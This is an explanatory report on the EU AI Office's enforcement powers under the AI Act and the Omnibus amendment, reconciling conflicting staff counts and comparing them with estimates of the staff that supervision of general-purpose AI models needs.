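# Staffing and enforcement capacity of the EU AI Office

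## What is the EU AI Office, and what does the AI Act ask of it?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that implements and enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It deals mainly with companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models, require changes and impose fines. The EU expanded the office's job only days before these powers took effect. Lawmakers and researchers have argued since 2024 that the office has too few staff to enforce the law, and too few with the right skills.

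### Systems, models and systemic risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its scope article, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This matters because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

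Much of the Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, according to the risk of their use. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in critical infrastructure. These are legal if the provider meets a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems have to meet transparency requirements; for example, a chatbot has to tell people that they are talking to a machine. All other systems are largely free of obligations.

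A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A model is the trained component from which a company builds a system, and thousands of systems can be built on one model. The legal definition, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* reproduces beside the text of that article, requires a model to display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The distinction between model and system determines who supervises a company and how large a fine it risks.

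Every GPAI provider must document its model, inform authorities and the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls GPAI models with systemic risk, have further duties because these models could cause large-scale harm. Examples of systemic risks in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a bulletin of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

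Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. Joel Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Whether a few large companies sign therefore affects how much checking the office has to do.

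### Six units inside a Commission department

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's digital department, and under that department's annual management plan. The office was to be staffed by people already working on AI in DG CNECT or redeployed within the department. The AI Act also treats the office as a function of the Commission. Under the definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, every reference to the AI Office in the law means the Commission, so a fine from the office is legally a Commission decision.

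In May 2026 the European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed six units and two advisers, with more than 125 staff. Two of the units are responsible for the AI Act. Regulation and Compliance (A2) handles legal interpretation, investigations and sanctions, and AI Safety (A3) assesses the most advanced models and their systemic risks. The other four units (Excellence in AI and Robotics, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science) mostly fund research and encourage more people and firms to use AI. One adviser covers international affairs, and the other is the Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, for that post in 2026.

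The office has had a mixed role since the 2024 decision, which tasked it with both supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and investigating infringements. Its total headcount is therefore a poor measure of its strength as an enforcer.

### The powers over model providers, in order of use

The office said in an FAQ that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers before using any formal powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Until August 2026 it had few other tools, and it expects the dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify now that it has formal powers.

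The formal sequence starts with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and for any additional information necessary to assess compliance. According to RGPD's *Article 91*, the office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it sends the request. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts who advise the office, can also ask the Commission to send a request if it substantiates the need. Reading the reply and noticing what is missing from it takes more work than writing the request.

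Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the office can evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how deep such an evaluation may go. The Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and its internal state during use, which the Commission may also modify. It may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the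 tests. These strong rights also place a burden on the office, because the decision demanding access has to specify the technical means, the components and the time limit, and someone at the office has to know enough about the model to specify them.

The Commission can have outside experts do the testing. It may appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose other experts through an open call. It must then examine each expert's independence, including any contract with the provider in question or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This check may exclude some of the best candidates, because many of the people able to test a frontier model have worked with the few companies that build them.

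Article 93 covers corrective measures. Christoph describes increasingly severe measures: the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, then to reduce a systemic risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Here too, a structured dialogue may come first. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, much as it does in competition cases. The Commission gave itself a faster route for emergencies in its July rules. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of infringement before it opens proceedings.

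Fines stand behind all of this. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, its official consolidated text of the provision, the ceiling is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine where a provider, intentionally or negligently,

- infringes its obligations under the Act,
- ignores a request under Article 91 or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly,
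- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, or
- refuses access to its model for an evaluation under Article 92.

For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds. The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems.

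The Commission cannot fine a provider quickly. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. If asked, it must give the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts access to its file, and if confidentiality is disputed, it must weigh the right to be heard against the harm of disclosure for each document. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A case against a large developer therefore needs lawyers long after the engineers have finished their work.

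A GPAI provider that neglects its duties as a model provider risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover. Some reports give the maximum as 7%, but that is the ceiling under Article 99(3) for prohibited practices, which concern AI systems. The two are easy to confuse because the same company can face both ceilings and, since the summer of 2026, the same enforcer for both. For example, a developer might build an image model and sell an image generator based on it. If it keeps no proper documentation for the model, the limit is 3%. If the generator readily produces sexual images of real people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards, the developer breaks one of the prohibitions, and the limit is 7%.

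### Who supervises what

The Commission alone supervises GPAI models, through the AI Office. The office also supervises some AI systems, while the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees those that EU institutions and bodies use, and national authorities in the 27 member states oversee the rest.

The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, expanded the office's responsibilities in July 2026. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's chronology, Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. The original Act already gave the office a role where one company had developed both the model and the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, gives the office sole authority over such systems and extends the rule to companies that belong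 to the same undertaking, roughly a corporate group. It also gives the office authority over every AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

The AI Office now supervises a chatbot if the company that provides it also trained the underlying model. If a start-up in Lyon builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the French authorities supervise the tool and the office supervises the model. Companies that use a system also mostly stay under national supervision, unless they are its provider or part of the provider's group.

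Four exceptions leave systems with national authorities even where model and system come from the same provider:

- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border management authorities or financial institutions provide, in so far as Article 74(6) of the Act covers them;
- systems for the administration of justice.

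The legislators justify the exceptions by saying that such areas already have specialised supervisors. The exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms and search engines.

The office gained a second set of powers along with its responsibility for AI systems, and in some respects these go further than its powers over models. It can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93 give it no such powers over model providers. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply. In cases of non-compliance, it may recover the full cost of its work, including staff, from the company.

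The new duties are less conspicuous but more certain to take up time. Providers of high-risk systems that the office supervises must report serious incidents to it. When a national authority suspects an infringement and asks the office to act, the office has four months to announce that it will or explain why it won't. The office is also responsible for conformity assessments before certain high-risk systems reach the market, but its staff are spared this work because the Omnibus requires the Commission to delegate it to accredited testing bodies, which the provider pays. In AI Act cases involving platforms, the office can use evidence that the Commission gathered under the DSA only if the company agrees.

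### What applies when

The Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the start date for the office's powers over GPAI providers.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of new GPAI models |
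| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Obligations for GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
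| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The workload therefore grows in steps, which gives the office some time to recruit. The office cannot enforce the rules on older models until August 2027. For the systems that the Omnibus added, it currently has to enforce only the prohibitions and the transparency rules. The much longer list of high-risk requirements takes effect in December 2027.

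The legislators recognised that larger tasks need more people. A new Article 64(3) entitles the office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, and an explanatory, non-binding recital in the European Union's amending regulation calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise". Neither passage specifies a number of posts or a sum of money. Article 64(3) applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office gets only the staff that the ordinary budget negotiations allow.

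## How many people work at the office, and how many of them on the AI Act?

The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, and 72 of them worked in the two units responsible for the AI Act, with 34 in Regulation and Compliance and 38 in AI Safety. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, got these figures from a Commission official three days before the enforcement powers took effect. Other articles from the same summer put the number at 35, 36, 40 or 71. Most of these figures are right, but they count different things.

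### The promise of 80 posts

According to Axel Voss (2024) in *Getting serious about AI rules*, the Commission promised 80 additional staff to implement the AI Act when the Parliament and the member states agreed on the law in December 2023. This was its first staffing promise, made before the office existed. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had worked on the Act as a shadow rapporteur, following it for his political group.

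The numbers varied in the following months. In February 2024, *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) reported a plan to hire some 100 people, citing the minutes of a meeting at which member states had questioned the plan. In May, Euronews (2024) reported a planned total of 140, of whom the Commission still had to recruit some 80. That leaves about 60 people who were there from the start, which fits the Commission's decision to build the office around existing staff.

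The Commission had kept its promise of 80 new staff by the summer of 2026 if the promise covered the whole office, which had grown by about 85 people, from about 60 to 145. It has not kept the promise if the 80 were all meant to work on the AI Act, as Voss understood it, because the two AI Act units have 72 people in total, fewer than 80 even if all of them were new.

Voss anticipated this in December 2024, when he complained that the staff count "seems to be spread across the AI Office" and covered tasks such as international coordination and AI for societal good, which he thought deserved their own staff. A job notice from the same month supports his complaint. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) invited lawyers and policy officers to apply to the office as a whole, and successful candidates could be placed in any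 of its five units, including those for robotics and innovation policy.

### From 85 people to 145

The figure of 140 was originally a plan, but some readers probably mistook it for a headcount. The Commission's press release of 29 May 2024, reprinted by the business association EACCNL, announced that the office "will employ more than 140 staff". In Ireland, the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported the same day that the office would have these staff when it began work on 16 June.

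Six months after the AI Office started work, Voss counted around 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act. The Commission's job notice helps to explain why there were so few. Recruitment from its first calls, published in March 2024 for technology specialists and administrative assistants, was still under way in December, and the Commission was only then looking for lawyers.

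By the autumn of 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but in July 2026 the office was still some 15 people short of that. Departures may explain part of the shortfall. Transformer found at least two people who had left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

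In May 2026, the European Commission's web page about the office still gave the previous year's figure.

The next official figure came in answer to a parliamentary question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists group. Prompted by news about Mythos, an advanced model from the American developer Anthropic, he asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, answered that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit. About two years after the May 2024 announcement, the office had thus reached the size announced then.

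Virkkunen answered the question about advanced models, but her figures leave out the Regulation and Compliance unit, so they don't show how many people enforce the AI Act. That number became public only at the end of July.

### Why the press gave so many figures

Most of the conflicting numbers appeared within a few days around 2 August 2026, when enforcement began. The highest, 145, covers everyone in the office, including the people who fund robotics research and promote the use of AI in hospitals.

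The figure of 71 comes from a Cypriot news report, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and covers staff in Regulation and Compliance and in AI Safety together. Adding up the official's figures in Soares's article gives 72 for the same measure. One person joining or leaving would account for the difference.

The figure of 36 covers only the AI Safety unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* explains in the text that this unit evaluates cutting-edge models. But its headline calls it the unit "wielding" the new powers, so anyone who reads only the headline will think the EU has just 36 people to use them. The other unit, which is nearly as large, handles the office's investigations and sanctions.

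It is less clear which staff the figure of "about 35" counts. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement" and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The figure is close to the size of either unit. If enforcement means opening cases and imposing fines, it best fits Regulation and Compliance, which has 34 people. But a case about systemic risk also needs people who can test the model, and including them doubles the number.

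In Virkkunen's answer, 40 is the approximate size of the AI Safety unit, but the 40 that Politis mentions right after the 71 is the number of contract jobs the Commission hopes to fill in the two units during 2027.

The number 38 causes the worst confusion because it is both the size of the AI Safety unit and the number of extra posts the Commission has proposed for the office. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press story of 31 July, wrote that the EU was rolling out a new team that day and expanding the office by 38 people. Soares had reported a day earlier that these 38 posts were a proposal, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A post is a budgeted job, whether or not anyone has been hired to do it, and in July 2026 these jobs did not yet have a budget.

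The figures for the AI Safety unit still differ. Virkkunen put its staff at over 40, The Next Web at 36 and the Commission official at 38, all within a few months. Some staff may have left, or the higher figure may include people whom the others exclude, such as trainees or experts on loan from national governments. The difference is too small to matter for most purposes.

The latest figure for the AI Safety unit is about 40 people, from a New York Times article of 27 September summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The unit therefore grew little, if at all, in the first two months of enforcement.

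The table lists the plans and counts by date.

| Date | Number | What it covers | Plan or people in place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 80 | Extra staff to implement the AI Act | Plan | Voss |
| February 2024 | About 100 | New staff for the office | Plan | Kroet |
| May 2024 | 140 | Whole office, with some 80 still to recruit | Plan | Euronews |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office | People | Voss |
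| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff working on the AI Act | People | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office | People | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Whole office | People | Pisonero Hernández |
| Mid-2026 | Over 40 | AI Safety | People | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety | People | The Next Web |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Whole office | People | Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 34 | Regulation and Compliance | People | Soares |
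| 30 July 2026 | 38 | AI Safety | People | Soares |
| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | Regulation and Compliance plus AI Safety | People | Politis |
| September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety | People | Uuk |

### How fast the AI Act units have grown

Only two of these dates, December 2024 and July 2026, have figures for both the whole office and the staff working on the AI Act. Over those 19 months, the AI Act staff more than doubled, while the whole office grew by about 70%.

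| | December 2024 | July 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 85 | 145 | 71% |
| AI Act staff | 30 | 72 | 140% |
| Everyone else | 55 | 73 | 33% |
| AI Act staff as a share of the office | 35% | 50% | |

The office gained 60 people, and 42 of them (70%) went to work on the AI Act. The Commission has therefore shifted the balance towards enforcement, though half of the office still works on other things.

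The starting figure is less certain than the final one. Voss's numbers are rounded, and he was using them to argue that the office was "massively understaffed". He also counted people working specifically on the AI Act, who may not be exactly the people in the two units. If he left out a few assistants or managers there, the table overstates the growth. Still, unless the two units had more than 36 people in December 2024, their staff has at least doubled since.

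Part of the growth elsewhere may be due to reorganisation. The Commission's notice of December 2024 listed five units, and its current web page lists a sixth, AI in Health and Life Science. If that unit's staff came from another part of the Commission, they added to the office's headcount without the Commission hiring anyone.

The office grew more slowly as the start of its enforcement powers approached. In the nine months or so up to the autumn of 2025, it grew from about 85 people to more than 125, or by at least four a month. Over the next ten months it added at most 20 people, or two a month. The 2025 count doesn't list the AI Act units separately, so their staffing may have changed at a different rate.

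### What the headcounts hide

Only some of the 72 people in the two units are investigators. The Commission has not published a breakdown by job, but its recruitment notices give an idea of who works there. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for contract staff mainly for these two units, lists technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The operations specialists would sort incoming messages, track deadlines, prepare briefings, organise meetings and help with procurement. The paralegals would manage case files, draft correspondence and make a first review of evidence. Enforcement depends on this work, because a missed deadline or a badly kept file can lose a case in court. But operations specialists and paralegals don't evaluate models or decide whether a provider has broken the law.

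The lawyers also have work besides cases. In the summer of 2026 the Regulation and Compliance unit advertised for another legal officer. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), the advertisement for the post, lists investigations and compliance assessments alongside work on secondary legislation, guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards. The officer may also have to advise member states and answer companies' questions. How the unit divides its time between writing rules and enforcing them is not public, though it matters a good deal when there are only 34 people.

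Many of the 72 are also new. If Voss's count of 30 in December 2024 was about right, at least 42 have joined the two units since then, and more if some of the original 30 have left. The headcount doesn't distinguish a lawyer in their first week from one who helped write the guidelines.

On the other hand, the AI Act units get help that the figures leave out. Virkkunen said in the reply to Müller that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports DG CNECT and its cybersecurity unit. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, so in that case some of the expertise most relevant to the model was outside the AI Office. The Scientific Panel and other outside experts also help without being on the staff, and colleagues in the office's other four units may help too. But all of them have other work to do, so the AI Act units cannot rely on them as they do on their own staff.

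Another weakness of the comparison over time is that the job has changed. In December 2024, the office's 30 people were preparing for rules that did not yet apply. As of July 2026, its 72 people have to enforce those rules and, because of the AI Omnibus, supervise many more AI systems. Each person may well have more to do, even though there are 2.4 times as many of them.

These are counts of people, so someone who works half-time counts as one. But the Commission estimates its staffing needs in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is the work of one person employed full-time for a year. Seventy-two people can provide at most 72 FTEs, and fewer if some work part-time or if a job stays empty for several months between contracts.

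## How many people would the job need?

Published estimates imply that the AI Act needs between about 110 and more than 200 people. The two AI Act units had 72 in July 2026. The lower number follows from the Commission's own figures, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160, and Axel Voss asked for more than 200. The three estimates cover different tasks, and neither the Commission nor Voss published a calculation that an outsider could check.

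### The Commission's estimate of 53

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, it attached a financial statement, which sets out what a proposal will cost and how many staff it will take. In the statement, part of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it estimated that the office would need 53 FTEs for the tasks that the proposal added. The supervision of GPAI models is not among them. For the AI systems that the proposal transferred from national authorities to the office, staff would have to

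- examine documentation, training and test data and, where necessary, the source code of high-risk systems;
- supervise tests in real-world conditions;
- evaluate risks and deal with serious incidents;
- check systems that their providers classify as not high-risk;
- handle complaints, order corrective measures and impose penalties, in cooperation with national authorities;
- carry out conformity assessments before certain systems reach the market.

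The office would also have to work out how to supervise AI agents, which can act on their own. By 2028 it would have to open an EU-level regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI systems under the regulator's supervision.

The Commission planned to move 15 people from other work and hire 38.

| Staff | FTEs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | Redeployed |
| Contract agents with legal and procedural expertise | 5 | Redeployed |
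| Contract agents for the sandbox | 3 | Redeployed |
| IT and administrative staff | 2 | Redeployed |
| External staff | 38 | New |
| Total | 53 | |

"External staff" means contract agents and experts on loan from national governments, not consultants. The Commission budgeted for 43 contract agents and five national experts, including the ten redeployed external staff.

In November 2025 the Commission wrote that current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". It was admitting that the office could not take on the new tasks with its existing staff. The sentence also implies that the office already had enough people to supervise GPAI models, which Voss and others dispute. It is weak evidence of that, because the office had no formal powers over GPAI providers at the time, so the Commission was making a forecast. The Commission was also writing to justify posts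 for a new law, not to review staffing for the old one.

The redeployment is also doubtful. According to the same statement, the office's staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act. Anyone who moves to the new tasks would therefore leave other work undone, unless their old task ends. The office would gain only 38 people for work that the Commission thought would take 53.

It is hard to tell where the 53 came from, because the statement does not estimate how many AI systems the office would supervise, how many complaints it would receive or how long a case would take. It lists the number of systems only as an indicator for the Commission to monitor later. The figure is a judgement, presumably by people who knew the work well, rather than the result of a published workload calculation.

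The job has also changed since the Commission made its estimate. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the member states wanted to restrict the powers the proposal gave the office. The exceptions in the final law and the delegation of conformity assessments reduce the work, while the extension to corporate groups increases it. Soares reported that the Commission was still asking for 38 posts in July 2026, so it apparently had not recalculated.

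### What a post costs

For 2027, the Commission budgeted €4.858 million for the 48 external staff, or about €101,000 each, and €0.940 million for the five officials, or €188,000 each. At the external staff rate, the 38 new posts would cost about €3.8 million a year.

The real cost is probably higher, because the Omnibus statement seems to leave out social contributions. A contract agent cost the Commission an average of €126,839 in 2025, including 24.2% for these contributions, according to its yearly accounts for the DSA, *overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026). Adding 24.2% to the €101,000 in the Omnibus statement gives almost the same amount. With the contributions included, the 38 posts would cost about €4.8 million a year.

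### The targets of 200 and 160

In December 2024, Voss wanted the two AI Act units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025. He put their current staff at around 30, so they would have had to grow almost sevenfold in a year.

Voss based his figure of 200 on the team enforcing the DSA, which Virkkunen had promised would reach that size by the end of 2025. He argued that the Commission should show the same ambition for AI. He added that the most advanced models would take up most of the capacity, because the office needs experts on every systemic risk, on the market and on the law, and has to move as fast as the technology. These are good reasons to employ many kinds of specialist, but they would support a target of 120 as well as one of 200. Voss's figure also doesn't allow for the additional AI systems, because he was writing before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

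Pour Demain's recommendation is narrower and less urgent. According to Christoph, the think tank found that the office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the figure shows that another group of specialists thinks the office is far too small but doesn't establish how many more people it needs.

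This 160 is easy to confuse with the 2025 hiring plan, which came to about the same number for the whole office. Transformer suggested that even the planned number might be too few, citing Voss. But the 200 people Voss demanded were for only two units, so the plan fell short of his demand by much more than 40 people.

### The DSA team as a benchmark

Voss's comparison with the DSA is reasonable. The same Commission department enforces both laws directly, against some of the same companies, and the DSA team started a few years earlier. The Commission also has to publish that team's costs, because the platforms pay them through a yearly fee.

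The DSA team grew more slowly than promised. Steger and Khan (2025) wrote in a parliamentary question hostile to the law, *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*, that the plan was to grow from 100 staff in 2024 to 200 by the end of 2025. They also cited a Commission statement that 150 people were already working on the DSA in January 2025. Three months later, a spokesperson told Euronews that there were 127. The figure of 150 may include people in other departments or people who worked on the DSA only part of the time.

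During 2025 the Commission recruited 80 people for the DSA, 54 for DG CNECT and 26 for its offices in the member states. Many arrived late in the year, so supervising platforms took only about 138 FTEs. That figure leaves out DSA work that the supervisory fee doesn't cover, such as monitoring national legislation. Judging by the payroll, all DSA work took roughly 158 FTEs.

These are yearly averages, so they don't show whether the team had 200 members in December. It had 127 in April and could have reached 200 only if nearly all the 80 recruits joined after that and hardly anyone left.

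By then the Commission had already decided that 200 was too few. In June 2025, in the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2025), it estimated that supervising the platforms would take 270 FTEs in 2026, almost twice the number it managed in 2025. The estimate covers seven kinds of work:

- identifying the platforms that fall under the Commission's supervision;
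- running IT systems;
- supporting the board of national regulators;
- building up expertise on new risks;
- legal support and casework;
- posting staff to member states and other countries;
- management and administration.

The Commission did not publish how many people each of these would need, so outsiders cannot check the total, just as they cannot check the 53 for the AI Office. But if the AI Office should match the DSA team, as Voss argued, the target is now 270 people.

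At the end of 2025 the team supervised 22 very large platforms and two search engines. These belonged to at most 19 companies, because Google had five of them and Meta had two. The Commission therefore had at least seven FTEs per company in 2025 and planned for at least 14 in 2026.

With seven people per company, the team did a good deal of work but reached few final decisions. In 2025 it sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings, sent seven sets of preliminary findings and made one company's commitments binding. It imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, in December 2025, two years after the first investigations began.

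The team also had a lot of outside help. It spent €21.2 million on staff for its supervision work and €21.4 million on tools and outside support, or about one euro for every euro of payroll. The €21.4 million included €5 million for expertise from the EU's intellectual property office and €3.4 million for contracted IT experts. For the AI Office's new tasks in 2027, the Commission planned €5.8 million for staff and just under €2 million for everything else, or about 34 cents for every euro of payroll. The office has other money for its work on models, but on these figures its new staff would have to do more of the work themselves.

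It is uncertain how well the ratio of staff to companies carries over to AI. Platforms differ by country and language, and the DSA team handles matters as varied as elections, unsafe products and the protection of children, whereas an AI model is much the same everywhere. But a developer may release several models in a year, and testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack takes rarer skills than reviewing a platform's complaints procedure.

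### Could a small team concentrate on a few providers?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that, given the shortage, the office should concentrate its staff on the few providers that develop the most capable models, and should act before a major incident forces it to. She suggested starting with cyber risks but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing has visibly gone wrong there yet.

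Touzet explained how to use a small team but did not claim that one is enough. But her argument can be extended to say that if most of the danger comes from a handful of companies, the office could do the most important part of its job with fewer than the 200 people Voss wanted.

The structure of the AI Act supports this, because its duties on large-scale harm fall only on the few providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the non-profit The Future Society published while legislators were still negotiating the Act, counted two providers at that level, one of them unconfirmed, and six at a tenth of that amount.

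The group has probably grown since. Soares names seven large companies that signed all or part of the Code of Practice, including Microsoft and X, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which has not signed, makes eight. Some of the eight may not have a model with systemic risk, and some companies outside the list may have one. But the number of companies with such a model is closer to ten than to a hundred.

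The main difficulty is that the office can't choose all of its work. Incident reports and requests from national authorities need an answer even if they have nothing to do with the leading developers. The rules on documentation and copyright apply to small GPAI providers too, and those providers have little reason to comply if the office never checks them.

The number of staff needed also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of providers. Touzet's three examples of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control) call for three kinds of expert, and the office needs all of them whether it supervises two companies or ten. It also needs people who can take a case to a court judgment, and the companies with the most capable models can afford excellent lawyers.

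### A rough calculation

The table shows how these choices affect the number of staff needed, assuming this equals the number of providers multiplied by the FTEs spent on each. It uses three levels of review. At the lowest, one person reads the provider's documents and follows up on gaps. The other two are the DSA team's level in 2025 and the level planned for it in 2026.

| Providers | Documents only (1 FTE each) | DSA level of 2025 (7 FTEs each) | DSA level planned for 2026 (14 FTEs each) |
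|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 56 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 112 |
| 20 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- A model provider takes as much work as a platform company.
- The work grows in proportion to the number of providers, although in reality some of it is the same for any number.
- One FTE is enough to review documents. This is a guess, with no data behind it.
- The staff do nothing else. They write no guidelines and supervise no AI systems.

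On these assumptions, the current 72 people could supervise eight providers at the DSA level of 2025 with 16 to spare, but they would be 40 short at the level planned for 2026. With 20 providers, they would be well short at either level.

Under Touzet's approach, the office might examine four providers closely, with 14 FTEs each, and assign one FTE to read the documents of each of 16 others. That takes 72 FTEs, so the two units could do it now, but only if they had no other work. Each provider that moves from the second group to the first adds 13 FTEs, so two more companies at the frontier would raise the need to 98.

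The depth of review affects the workload more than the number of providers does. Reviewing eight providers instead of four doubles the work, but moving from a review of documents to the DSA level of 2025 multiplies it by seven. Much of the disagreement about staffing is therefore probably about how thoroughly the office should check what companies tell it.

### The gap between staff and estimates

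The table compares each estimate with the 72 AI Act staff of July 2026. The Commission's total of 110 adds the 38 planned posts to those 72, and it holds only if the Commission was right that existing staff were enough for the old tasks. The costs assume that every new person is a contract agent at about €126,000 a year.

| Estimate | Tasks it covers | People needed | Missing in July 2026 | Missing if the 38 posts are filled | Yearly cost of closing the July gap |
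|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | GPAI models and the AI systems added by the Omnibus | About 110 | 38 | 0 | €4.8 million |
| Pour Demain | GPAI models only, by 2030 | At least 160 | At least 88 | At least 88 | €11 million or more |
| Voss | The whole work of the two units before the Omnibus, by the end of 2025 | More than 200 | More than 128 | More than 90 | More than €16 million |

The Commission requested the 38 posts for AI systems, not for models, so they don't reduce the gap in Pour Demain's row. The gap would widen if the 15 redeployed people came from the two AI Act units. That would leave 57 people to supervise models, at least 103 short of Pour Demain's target.

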